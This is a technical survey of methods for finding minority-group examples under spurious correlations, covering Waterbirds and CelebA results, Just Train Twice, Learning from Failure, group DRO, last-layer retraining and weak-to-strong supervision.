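# Using disagreement between weak labels and a strong student to find minority-group examples

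## Minority groups, weak labels and what it means to flag an example

A spurious correlation is a correlation in the training data between the label and a feature that does not determine it. A classifier that relies on this correlation does well on most examples but badly on the few where the correlation does not hold. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed ways to find those few automatically, often by looking for examples where a model's prediction conflicts with the label or with another model's prediction.

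The usual test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset introduced by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. The researchers cut each bird out of its original photograph and pasted it onto a picture of water or of forest. In the training set they matched the bird to its usual background 95% of the time. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the resulting counts:

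| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Suppose a classifier predicts "landbird" for every land background and "waterbird" for every water background. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95.0%, and wrong on the other 240. Each combination of label and background is a group. The majority groups are the two where the label matches the background, and the minority groups are the two where it doesn't (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land).

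The background here is a spurious feature, or shortcut, which *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) defines as a feature that predicts the label without being causally related to it. The bird is the core feature, which determines the label in every group. These roles depend on the task. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), points out that if the aim were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. The images would be the same, so a method needs information beyond the images to identify which feature is spurious.

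Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on input $x_i$ with label $y_i$. The literature calls this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Minority examples supply only 5% of the terms in the Waterbirds sum, so the average can look excellent while the model fails on them. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst. The background-only classifier has an average accuracy of 95% on the training set and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

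Real networks are less extreme. Sagawa and colleagues trained one on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and measured 97.3% average accuracy on test images (weighting the groups as in the training set) and 60.0% on the worst group. The same network classified every training image correctly, including the 240 from minority groups. A network that has fitted all of its labels no longer disagrees with any of them, so its disagreements can't be used to flag examples. Worst-group accuracy after ordinary training on this dataset also varies between papers. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports 72.6%, and *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports 57.3%. A method's gain is therefore best judged against the baseline in its own paper.

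Networks take the shortcut partly because they learn it faster. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, tracked a network's outputs on landbirds with land backgrounds, using the full image, the bird alone and the background alone. The response to the background settled much sooner than the response to the bird. They also analyzed a simplified model of training in which $\alpha$ is the majority's share of the data, and $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features. They proved that if $\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$, there is an initial period in which the expected loss is above $\log 2$, the loss of a coin-flip guess, on every minority example, and below it on every majority example. At $\alpha=0.95$, the condition holds when the background is more than about 1.11 times as strong a feature as the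 bird. This gives a theoretical reason to expect early mistakes to fall on the minority, though the result doesn't establish how long the initial period lasts.

Three other benchmarks recur in this literature:

- CelebA holds 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, with blond or non-blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature; only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men.
- CivilComments holds online comments with the label toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity such as female, Muslim or Black.
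- MultiNLI holds pairs of sentences in which the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which is more common in contradictions.

CivilComments fits the Waterbirds pattern poorly because its "minority" is not rare and the shortcut is at most partial. LaBonte and colleagues count 90,337 non-toxic training comments that mention an identity and 12,731 toxic ones that do not, so the correlation between identity mentions and toxicity fails on 38% of the data. A classifier that called a comment toxic whenever it mentioned an identity would be right 62% of the time, well below the 89% it could get by calling nothing toxic. The groups also differ between papers. The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) tracks eight identities separately, which gives overlapping groups, while LaBonte and colleagues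 merge them into a single yes-or-no feature and get four groups. Worst-group figures from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

### Labels from a weaker model

So far the labels have been true. In weak-to-strong training they come from a model, and may be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the set-up at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem, that of people supervising models more capable than themselves. It runs as follows:

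1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Run the weak supervisor on examples it has not trained on, and record its predictions as weak labels.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels.
4. For comparison, fine-tune the same large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling.

Their summary measure is the performance gap recovered, which is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's, divided by the ceiling accuracy minus the supervisor's. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, plain fine-tuning typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Burns and colleagues propose that this works because the large model already represents the task from pretraining, so the weak labels only have to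 elicit it. But the student can also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes, especially systematic ones, and they describe the setting as a hard debiasing problem in which the bias is unknown.

A spurious correlation can make the mistakes systematic. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) distinguishes between a spurious correlation in the small labelled set that trains the supervisor and one in the large unlabelled set that the supervisor then labels. The minority may be scarce in either set or both, and its share can differ between them.

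In an idealised case, the weak supervisor is the background-only classifier from above, and it labels the Waterbirds images. It gets 4,555 labels right and 240 wrong, and it labels all 56 waterbirds on land "landbird". A student that classifies by the bird disagrees with exactly those 240 wrong labels and is right every time. A student that has picked up the shortcut agrees with every label, so a search for disagreement finds nothing. Under true labels, the shortcut model disagrees with the labels on the same 240 images and is wrong every time. Disagreement can point to minority examples in both settings, but it marks a label error under these weak labels and a model error under true labels.

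### Signals and uses

Flagging an example means using an automatic rule to mark it as likely to belong to a minority group. Three signals are easy to confuse here, partly because papers describe all of them in terms of disagreement or confidence.

A model disagrees with an example's label when it gives the highest probability to a different class. *Just Train Twice* collects the examples on which a briefly trained first model disagrees with the label and calls them the error set. The disagreement is confident when the model gives the other class a high probability. Checking an example for either kind of disagreement requires a label.

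*Two models disagree with each other.* This test flags an example without using its label. LaBonte and colleagues obtained their best overall results by comparing a fully trained network with an early-stopped version of it. The test misses images on which both networks make the same mistake.

Liu, Dong and Lei rank examples by the entropy of the student's prediction, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one class. They keep the examples with the lowest entropy, where the student is most confident, whether or not it agrees with the weak label. This method doesn't search for minority-group examples, and in their experiments the subset it kept tended to leave them out.

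Two models might classify a correctly labelled picture of a waterbird on land differently. Model A gives "landbird" a probability of 0.97, so it confidently disagrees with the label. Model B agrees with the label, but gives "waterbird" a probability of only 0.55. High-confidence selection would probably keep the picture if it used model A and discard it if it used model B. If a weak supervisor then relabels the picture "landbird", model A agrees with the new label and model B disagrees. The relabelling doesn't change either model's confidence or their disagreement with each other.

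Kumar uses a signal outside this list, flagging an image if blurring it changes the class that a fully trained model predicts. The theory is that a network memorises minority images one by one, and that memorised answers are fragile. The method compares a single model's predictions on the original and blurred images, and doesn't use labels to decide what to flag.

Once an example is flagged, it can be given more weight, dropped or given a new label. *Just Train Twice* gives error-set examples more weight by repeating each one many times in a second round of training. Dropping examples is equivalent to training on a chosen subset. Fazla and Hashemi keep as little as 10% of the training data, selecting informative examples both with and without the spurious correlation. LaBonte and colleagues request labels only for the held-out examples where their two networks disagree, which are less than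 3% of the held-out set.

Whether to upweight, drop or relabel a flagged example depends on whether its existing label is correct. A correctly labeled waterbird on land is rare and useful, so giving it more weight should help, and dropping it would waste a good example. If a weak supervisor has labeled it a landbird, giving it more weight reinforces the shortcut of classifying birds by their background. Dropping it removes the error but also loses the example, while relabeling it corrects the error but requires a new annotation.

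### Counting what a flag catches

Three numbers measure how well a rule flags minority examples. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are minority examples. Recall is the share of minority examples that the rule flags. Enrichment is precision divided by the minority's share of the whole dataset, so a rule that flags at random scores about 1.

For example, Kumar's blur test flagged 462 images in the Waterbirds training set, including 169 of the 240 minority images. Its precision is 169/462, or 36.6%, and its recall is 169/240, or 70.4%. Minority images make up 5.0% of the data, so enrichment is about 7.3, compared with a maximum of 20 for a rule that flags only minority images.

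These figures depend on what counts as a hit. *Just Train Twice* reports precision and recall for the single worst group, which on Waterbirds is the 56 waterbirds on land. By that definition, the blur test has 39 hits among the same 462 flags, so its precision is about 8%, though its enrichment barely changes (about 7.2). Precision figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers count hits the same way.

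Low precision is to be expected even from a good signal, because the majority is so large. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work this out for the error set of a model that follows the spurious feature except with a small probability $\epsilon$. If the correlation holds for a share $\rho$ of the data, the minority's share of the errors is

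$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, about 72% of flagged examples belong to minority groups, 14 times their share of the data. This falls to 50% at $\epsilon=0.05$ and 32% at $\epsilon=0.10$, because each extra percentage point of error on the majority adds about 45 Waterbirds images to the flagged set. A first model that followed the shortcut perfectly would flag exactly the minority examples, and a somewhat better classifier may well flag them less accurately.

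How much precision matters depends on how the flags are used. Kumar argues that false flags do little harm when the aim is to add weight, because they only make training repeat some majority images, whereas a missed minority image stays neglected. Consistent with this, rebalancing raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% even though nearly two-thirds of the flags were wrong, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. But this was a single run on one dataset, which is weak evidence for a general rule. If each flagged example instead needs a new label, every false flag adds to the labeling cost.

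Computing precision and recall requires group annotations, which label each example with the group it belongs to. Benchmarks have them, but they are rarely available in practice. Some methods use them for every training example, some use them only on a smaller validation set to choose settings such as when to stop training, and some do not use them at all. Using them only for validation is common, and it is easy to overlook when a paper describes its method as free of group labels. According to *ShortcutProbe* (2025), methods that infer the training groups, for instance from misclassified examples, still need group labels on validation data to specify which bias to address.

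It is still unclear which examples get flagged when nobody has labelled the groups. Some of the evidence on inferring groups automatically is discouraging. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, a method that infers groups from patterns in the parts of the input that drove a model's predictions. The inferred labels were as little as 20% accurate for minority groups, and correction methods usually did worse with these labels than with true annotations.

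## 2020–2021: giving more weight to examples a first model gets wrong

A network that learns the shortcut before the core feature should make its early mistakes mostly on minority examples. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) built a training method on this idea in *Learning from Failure*. They first tested when a spurious correlation does harm. They coloured the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset so that 99% of the images showed a digit in its own assigned colour, and trained a small network to name the digit. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, the network was right 50.3% of the time, against 96.4% for one trained without the correlation. When they instead made colour the label and the digit the spurious feature, accuracy was 99.97%. The correlation was equally strong both times, but it did harm only when the spurious feature was the easier one to learn.

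The loss curves also differed. With colour as the shortcut, the loss on majority examples fell quickly towards zero, while the loss on minority examples rose at first and fell only once the network had nearly fitted the majority. With the roles swapped, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. So where a shortcut does harm, a high loss early in training is a sign that an example belongs to the minority, and measuring that loss requires no group annotations.

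### A deliberately biased network

Nam and colleagues make the sign clearer by training two networks side by side. One is biased on purpose, and its losses determine how much weight each example gets in training the other, which is the one they keep. The biased network minimises a loss called generalized cross-entropy,

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p,y)=\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the example's label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0 this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, the usual loss for classifiers. At $q=1$ it is simply $1-p_y$.

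The gradient of the loss determines how each example changes the network, and for generalized cross-entropy it is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=p_y^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta}.$$

At $q=0.7$, the value they used, the multiplier is 0.93 for an example whose label has probability 0.9, but 0.20 at probability 0.1 and 0.04 at probability 0.01. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the network's raw score for the label is about ten times as large for the example at 0.01 as for the example at 0.9. Under the generalized version, it is less than half as large. This gives more influence to examples the network already fits well. Early in training these are mostly majority examples, so training keeps reinforcing the shortcut.

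Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) had already proposed this loss, in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, for data in which some labels are wrong. A network usually gives a wrong label a low probability, and the loss gives low-probability examples less weight, so errors in the labels affect training less. The loss does not distinguish mislabelled examples from rare ones. *Learning from Failure* relies on the same weighting, but assumes that the labels are right and that the examples given less weight are the valuable ones.

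The second network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example's loss is multiplied by

$$W(x)=\frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\mathrm{CE}(f_D(x),y)},$$

where $f_B$ is the biased network and $f_D$ the debiased one. Suppose that for a waterbird on land the biased network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.05 and the debiased network gives it 0.6. The losses are 3.00 and 0.51, and the weight is 0.85. For a landbird on land, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.8 for the correct label, the weight is 0.04. The method never flags an example outright. Weights vary continuously between 0 and 1 and change throughout training.

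On the coloured digits this raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%. The bias in the first network was essential. When that network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than with no correction. An ordinary network had learned enough about the shapes to classify about half of the minority digits correctly, whereas the biased one was close to random guessing on them. On CelebA, with hair colour as the label, accuracy on minority examples rose from 52.5% to 81.2%. With heavy makeup as the label, it rose only from 33.8% to 45.5%.

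### Just Train Twice

A year later Liu and colleagues dropped both the special loss and the parallel training. Just Train Twice uses an ordinary first model and computes its mistakes once:

1. Train a first model on the whole training set in the ordinary way, but only for $T$ epochs (passes through the data).
2. Run it on the same training set and collect every example that it misclassifies. This is the error set, $E$.
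3. Build a new training set that contains each error-set example $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model on the new set in the ordinary way, and keep that one.

The second model thus minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is $\lambda$ for examples in the error set and 1 for all others. With $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary training. The values they settled on were far from 1 for images: $T=60$ and $\lambda=100$ on Waterbirds, and $T=1$ and $\lambda=50$ on CelebA. On the two text datasets they used $T=2$ and $\lambda=6$.

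Early stopping matters because a network that has fitted every label leaves an empty error set. The training accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues report for Waterbirds suggest that a barely trained model catches nearly all of the smallest group along with many other images, while a more thoroughly trained one gives a cleaner but less complete set. After one epoch, their ordinary network misclassified 52 of the 56 waterbirds on land and about 610 other images. The minority groups hold only 240 images altogether, so more than 400 of its mistakes were on the majority. When they instead trained to convergence with a strong penalty on large parameters, the network made about 115 mistakes, 36 of them on waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds, and the final model's worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 and lower on either side.

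### What the error set held

The benchmarks come with group annotations, so Liu and colleagues could check which groups their flagged examples belonged to. Recall and precision here refer only to the worst group. The last column below is calculated from their other figures.

| | Recall | Precision | Worst group's share of the data | Error set's share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | about 5% |
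| CelebA | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | about 11% |

Recall is high except on MultiNLI, where the error set contains nearly a third of the training data but misses a third of the worst group. Precision is low on every dataset. Enrichment ranges from 2.2 on MultiNLI to 15.9 on Waterbirds.

The false flags help explain how such an imprecise set can be useful. Liu and colleagues also report enrichment for every group. Combined with the group sizes, these figures give the approximate make-up of the Waterbirds error set, which holds a little under 260 images. The last column shows the second model's training mix after each of those images is repeated 100 times.

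| | Share of training set | Images in error set | Share after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 4 | 13% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 69 | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 49 | 16% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 136 | 48% |

The background originally matches the bird in 95% of images, but after repetition it matches in only about 61%, so a classifier that relies on the background now has a high training loss. The false flags don't undo this effect because almost none of them are landbirds on land, the group that contributes most to the correlation. Repeating an image that the model would have learned anyway does little harm, as Kumar argued for the blur test.

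The recall of 87.5% applies only to the 56 waterbirds on land. The table shows that the error set contains only about 37% of the landbirds on water, so it catches about half of all minority images (118 of 240), with a precision of about 46%. Kumar's blur test caught 70% of all minority images at a precision of 37%, but it caught fewer of the waterbirds on land, 39 compared with 49 for the error set. This comparison is rough because the two results come from different training runs.

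More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, a majority group whose background agrees with the label. Liu and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set, and a partly trained model tends to predict the more common class, so it misclassifies many waterbirds regardless of background. The same happens on CelebA, where blond hair is the rare label. Blond women, who fit the correlation, appear in the error set at 5.4 times their usual rate and make up roughly three quarters of it. Women who are not blond appear at a hundredth of their usual rate, although Liu and colleagues class them as going against the correlation.

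On CivilComments, the error set has little to do with the shortcut. Toxic comments that mention an identity have an enrichment of about 8.5 whichever identity it is, while non-toxic ones are almost absent, at 0.03 to 0.09. Toxic comments make up about 11% of the data, so a set of all the toxic comments and nothing else would have an enrichment of about 9. The first model had evidently labelled nearly everything non-toxic, so its errors were roughly the toxic class, and selecting comments by their labels would have flagged nearly the same examples. The procedure gave almost no extra weight to non-toxic comments about Muslims or Black people, which are the comments this shortcut would most obviously cause a model to misclassify.

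### Worst-group accuracy against ordinary training and group DRO

The usual yardstick for these methods is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues. It uses the group annotation of every training example, and it minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the training examples in group $g$. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, and updates the model in proportion to the weight of the current example's group. Like the first stage of Just Train Twice, it works only if the network doesn't fit the training set perfectly. Trained to convergence with standard settings on CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1%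 on the worst group, because once every group's training loss is near zero there is no worst group left to improve. With strong regularisation or early stopping, group DRO did far better.

Liu and colleagues compared worst-group test accuracy on all four datasets. Their table includes CVaR DRO, an older method that needs no group annotations in training. It minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples that the model currently fits worst.

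| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

These 2021 scores are for ResNet-50 (an image network) and BERT (a language model), and are now useful for comparing methods. Just Train Twice beat ordinary training by 16.2 points on average. It closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, most of all on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

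The smallest gain came on MultiNLI, where the error set was least enriched. The 95% on CivilComments is less impressive than it looks, because group DRO is a weaker yardstick there than on the other datasets. Group DRO can't handle the dataset's 16 overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues ran it on four merged ones. They also note that balancing the two classes does about as well as group DRO there, which fits an error set made up mostly of toxic comments. Later evidence from outside the original four datasets is less favourable. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports 60.4% for Just Train Twice and 74.5% for group DRO.

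### Which flagged examples did the work

Liu and colleagues altered the Waterbirds error set to find out what mattered in it. When they replaced each flagged image with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%, so it was enough to have the right number of images from each group. Replacing the flagged majority images with random majority images, without regard to class, lowered worst-group accuracy significantly. About three quarters of all majority images are landbirds on land, so this swap removed much of the extra weight on waterbirds.

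Removing all the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. These images were all false flags and made up more than half of the set, so removing them raised precision without changing recall. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from keeping settings tuned for the full set.

Another comparison in Just Train Twice supports the same conclusion. It used the true annotations to give extra weight to all minority images and no others, which is equivalent to flagging them with perfect precision and recall. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below the 86.7% and 81.1% achieved by giving extra weight to the error set. Finding minority examples therefore can't fully explain the method's results. Much of the gain on these datasets seems to come from correcting the balance between classes, and later work considered class balancing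 as an alternative explanation for the whole effect.

Accurate flags can still be useful, but giving all flagged examples the same weight is a poor way to use them. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each true group in inverse proportion to its size and reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. This balances the classes and breaks the correlation at the same time. Kumar did something similar by combining the blur flags with the labels to form approximate groups. Almost all of the gain came from the two minority groups, while the majority groups lost one or two points each. But fixed weights can fail even with the true groups. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues got 64.8% this way, slightly less than the 66.4% from ordinary training, apparently because the network overfitted the rarest group at the expense of the others.

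### Recomputing the error set, and harder shortcuts

The second model soon learns many of the flagged examples, which is a possible reason to update the error set during training. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues replaced the error set with the second model's current mistakes every $K$ epochs and retuned the other settings for each value of $K$.

| Epochs between updates | Worst-group accuracy |
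|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% |
| 20 | 72.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% |
| 50 | 88.6% |
| Never | 86.7% |

Updating the error set frequently did harm, but updating it every 30 or 50 epochs did not and may even have helped slightly. The results therefore only partly support their conclusion that keeping the set fixed appears to be critical. Frequent updates probably do harm because a model that has just trained on heavily repeated minority images no longer gets them wrong, so its next mistakes fall elsewhere and the following update shifts the weight away from the minority. CVaR DRO, which in effect updates at every step, shows this instability. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of its selected examples fluctuated between 1% and 10%, compared with a steady 19% for the fixed error set.

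Another weakness is that backgrounds and colours are very easy shortcuts to learn, and real shortcuts may not always be. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built datasets in which the shortcut is only somewhat easier to learn than the core feature. In one, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the spurious feature is an accompanying picture of a truck or a car. They tried stopping the first model at each epoch and compared the inferred minority with the true one using the Jaccard score (the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either). On these datasets the score stayed below 0.5 at every epoch, and retraining with the best of the inferred sets did not improve worst-group accuracy.

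The second finding is the stronger one. The original Waterbirds error set has a Jaccard score of only about 0.31 by the group counts above, yet it still raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points. On the harder datasets, there seems to be no period in which the network has learned the shortcut but not the core feature. Qiu and colleagues found that the network learns the two together on those datasets, so its early mistakes are spread over both majority and minority groups. They also found that a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature still slows the learning of the core feature, so some shortcuts do harm without leaving a usable error set.

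One response is to bias the first model on purpose again. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) adds a separate trainable variable for each training example to the first network's output. This variable can fit the label of a hard example, so the network itself can rely on whatever is easy to learn. Removing the variables before collecting the mistakes is meant to give a better error set. Like generalized cross-entropy, this method still depends on the shortcut being easier to learn.

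### Settings chosen with group labels

Neither Learning from Failure nor Just Train Twice uses group annotations to train its models. But Liu and colleagues used them to choose $T$, $\lambda$, the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, by picking whatever gave the best worst-group accuracy on an annotated validation set. They also measured what happens when one chooses by average validation accuracy, for which ordinary labels are enough:

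| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three methods fall below the 72.6% and 47.2% that ordinary training achieved, although that baseline was itself tuned for worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy is a poor guide because a model can score well on it by relying on the shortcut. In these experiments, tuning for it typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training. Under these conditions, a network fits its whole training set, so a first model makes few mistakes to collect. Much of the measured benefit of Just Train Twice therefore depends on knowing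 the groups, even if only in the validation data, and later work looked for ways to tune without them.

Just Train Twice can work with few annotations. It reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, though it dropped to 76.0% with half that many. On CelebA, 993 images were enough for 82.2%. Waterbirds is a favorable case, however, because Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation set. A random sample of 119 images from the training distribution would typically contain one or two waterbirds on land, too few to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training data.

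Even a small annotated set requires someone to know what the spurious feature is, though an imperfect annotation can still help. When Sagawa and colleagues gave group DRO annotations for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes on CelebA, instead of gender, it scored 78.9% on the worst of the true groups, compared with 86.7% with the right annotation and 37.8% for ordinary training. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) systematically varied the groups across four datasets and included group DRO among the methods tested. Some choices of groups led to worse results than no correction. A gap in accuracy between two groups was not in itself a good reason to use those groups, since the gap could come from a spurious feature that was merely more common in one of them.

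## 2022–2023: retraining the last layer on examples where two models disagree

Just Train Twice discards its first network and trains a second one from scratch, but much of that work may be unnecessary. A neural classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, and a final linear layer, which turns those numbers into class scores $Wh(x)+b$. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that a spurious correlation does most of its harm in the final layer.

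They trained the same network on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. They then tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds on a plain grey background.

| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, full images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

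The network in the last row had no minority images in its training set, yet when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. The class scores for a full image were also roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. For a misclassified waterbird on land, the bird moves the score toward waterbird, but the land moves it further toward landbird. Lowering the weight on the background features would correct the prediction without changing the features.

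### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues call the resulting method deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network on the whole training set in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the feature extractor fixed.
3. From a held-out set with group annotations, take every example in the smallest group and an equal number at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced subset by logistic regression.

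They repeat the last two steps ten times with different random subsets and average the weights. They also penalise the absolute size of the weights, which drives many to zero. On Waterbirds, the balanced subset has only about 500 images for 2,048 features, and worst-group accuracy drops from 92.9% to 87.7% without the penalty.

The method needs no group annotations on the training set, but it needs them for the whole validation set, both to fit the last layer and to choose the strength of the penalty. Just Train Twice used the same validation annotations for tuning only. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should also train on them. Their worst-group results support this:

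| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting, reusing training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Deep feature reweighting, held-out data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

When it uses held-out data, the method roughly matches group DRO while needing fewer group annotations, except on MultiNLI. Reusing the training data works less well, even when it offers more minority examples. On CelebA, retraining with the 182 blond men in the validation set gave a better result than retraining with the 1,387 in the training set. The feature extractor has already fitted the training photographs, so their features differ from those of new photographs of blond men. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed the blond men from the first stage of training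 and used them only to refit the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 80.7% to 89.0%.

The premise that the network has already learned the core features does not always hold. On Waterbirds it depends on pretraining with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network trained on Waterbirds alone scored 6.9% on the worst group, and refitting its last layer raised this only to 53.9%. In a harder test, Kirichenko and colleagues joined a simple digit to a photograph of a car or truck and made the digit a perfect predictor of the label. They could not recover the vehicle well from the network's features, although they could when the correlation between digit and label was 99%. The premise does hold for the usual benchmarks. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* reports that features from ordinary training are highly competitive with those from methods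 designed for group robustness, and that architecture and pretraining strongly affect their quality.

Better worst-group accuracy also does not prove that the shortcut is gone. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign ones. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, while accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some of the features that kept a large weight responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion when it was alone, and a linear layer can't separate two signals within the same feature. The evidence about these features comes from heat maps for a few images, which Le and colleagues caution may be inaccurate.

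### Retraining with balanced classes

LaBonte and colleagues asked how much of this benefit requires group annotations. Their simplest alternative, class-balanced last-layer retraining, refits the last layer on held-out data sampled equally from each class instead of each group. It needs only class labels, and because they used fixed settings, they didn't need group labels for tuning either. It nearly matched deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds and CivilComments but trailed it by 13 points on CelebA and 6 on MultiNLI.

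LaBonte and colleagues also tried last-layer retraining without any additional data. They trained a network on 95% of the training set and refit the last layer on the other 5%, with balanced classes in both stages. Compared with class-balanced training on the full set, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments and from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA. It hardly changed on Waterbirds at this split and fell by 3 points on MultiNLI. They called the improvement a "free lunch" and did not explain why it occurred even though both parts of the data had the same group imbalance.

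In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, an overlapping team (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) later varied the ratio of minority to majority examples separately in the training set and the held-out set. Refitting the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. With no class balancing in either stage, refitting was no better than ordinary training on any of the four benchmarks. The team attributes the "free lunch" on CelebA and CivilComments largely to a weak baseline. Drawing equally from the classes while training a whole network can damage worst-group accuracy, and refitting the last layer repairs the damage.

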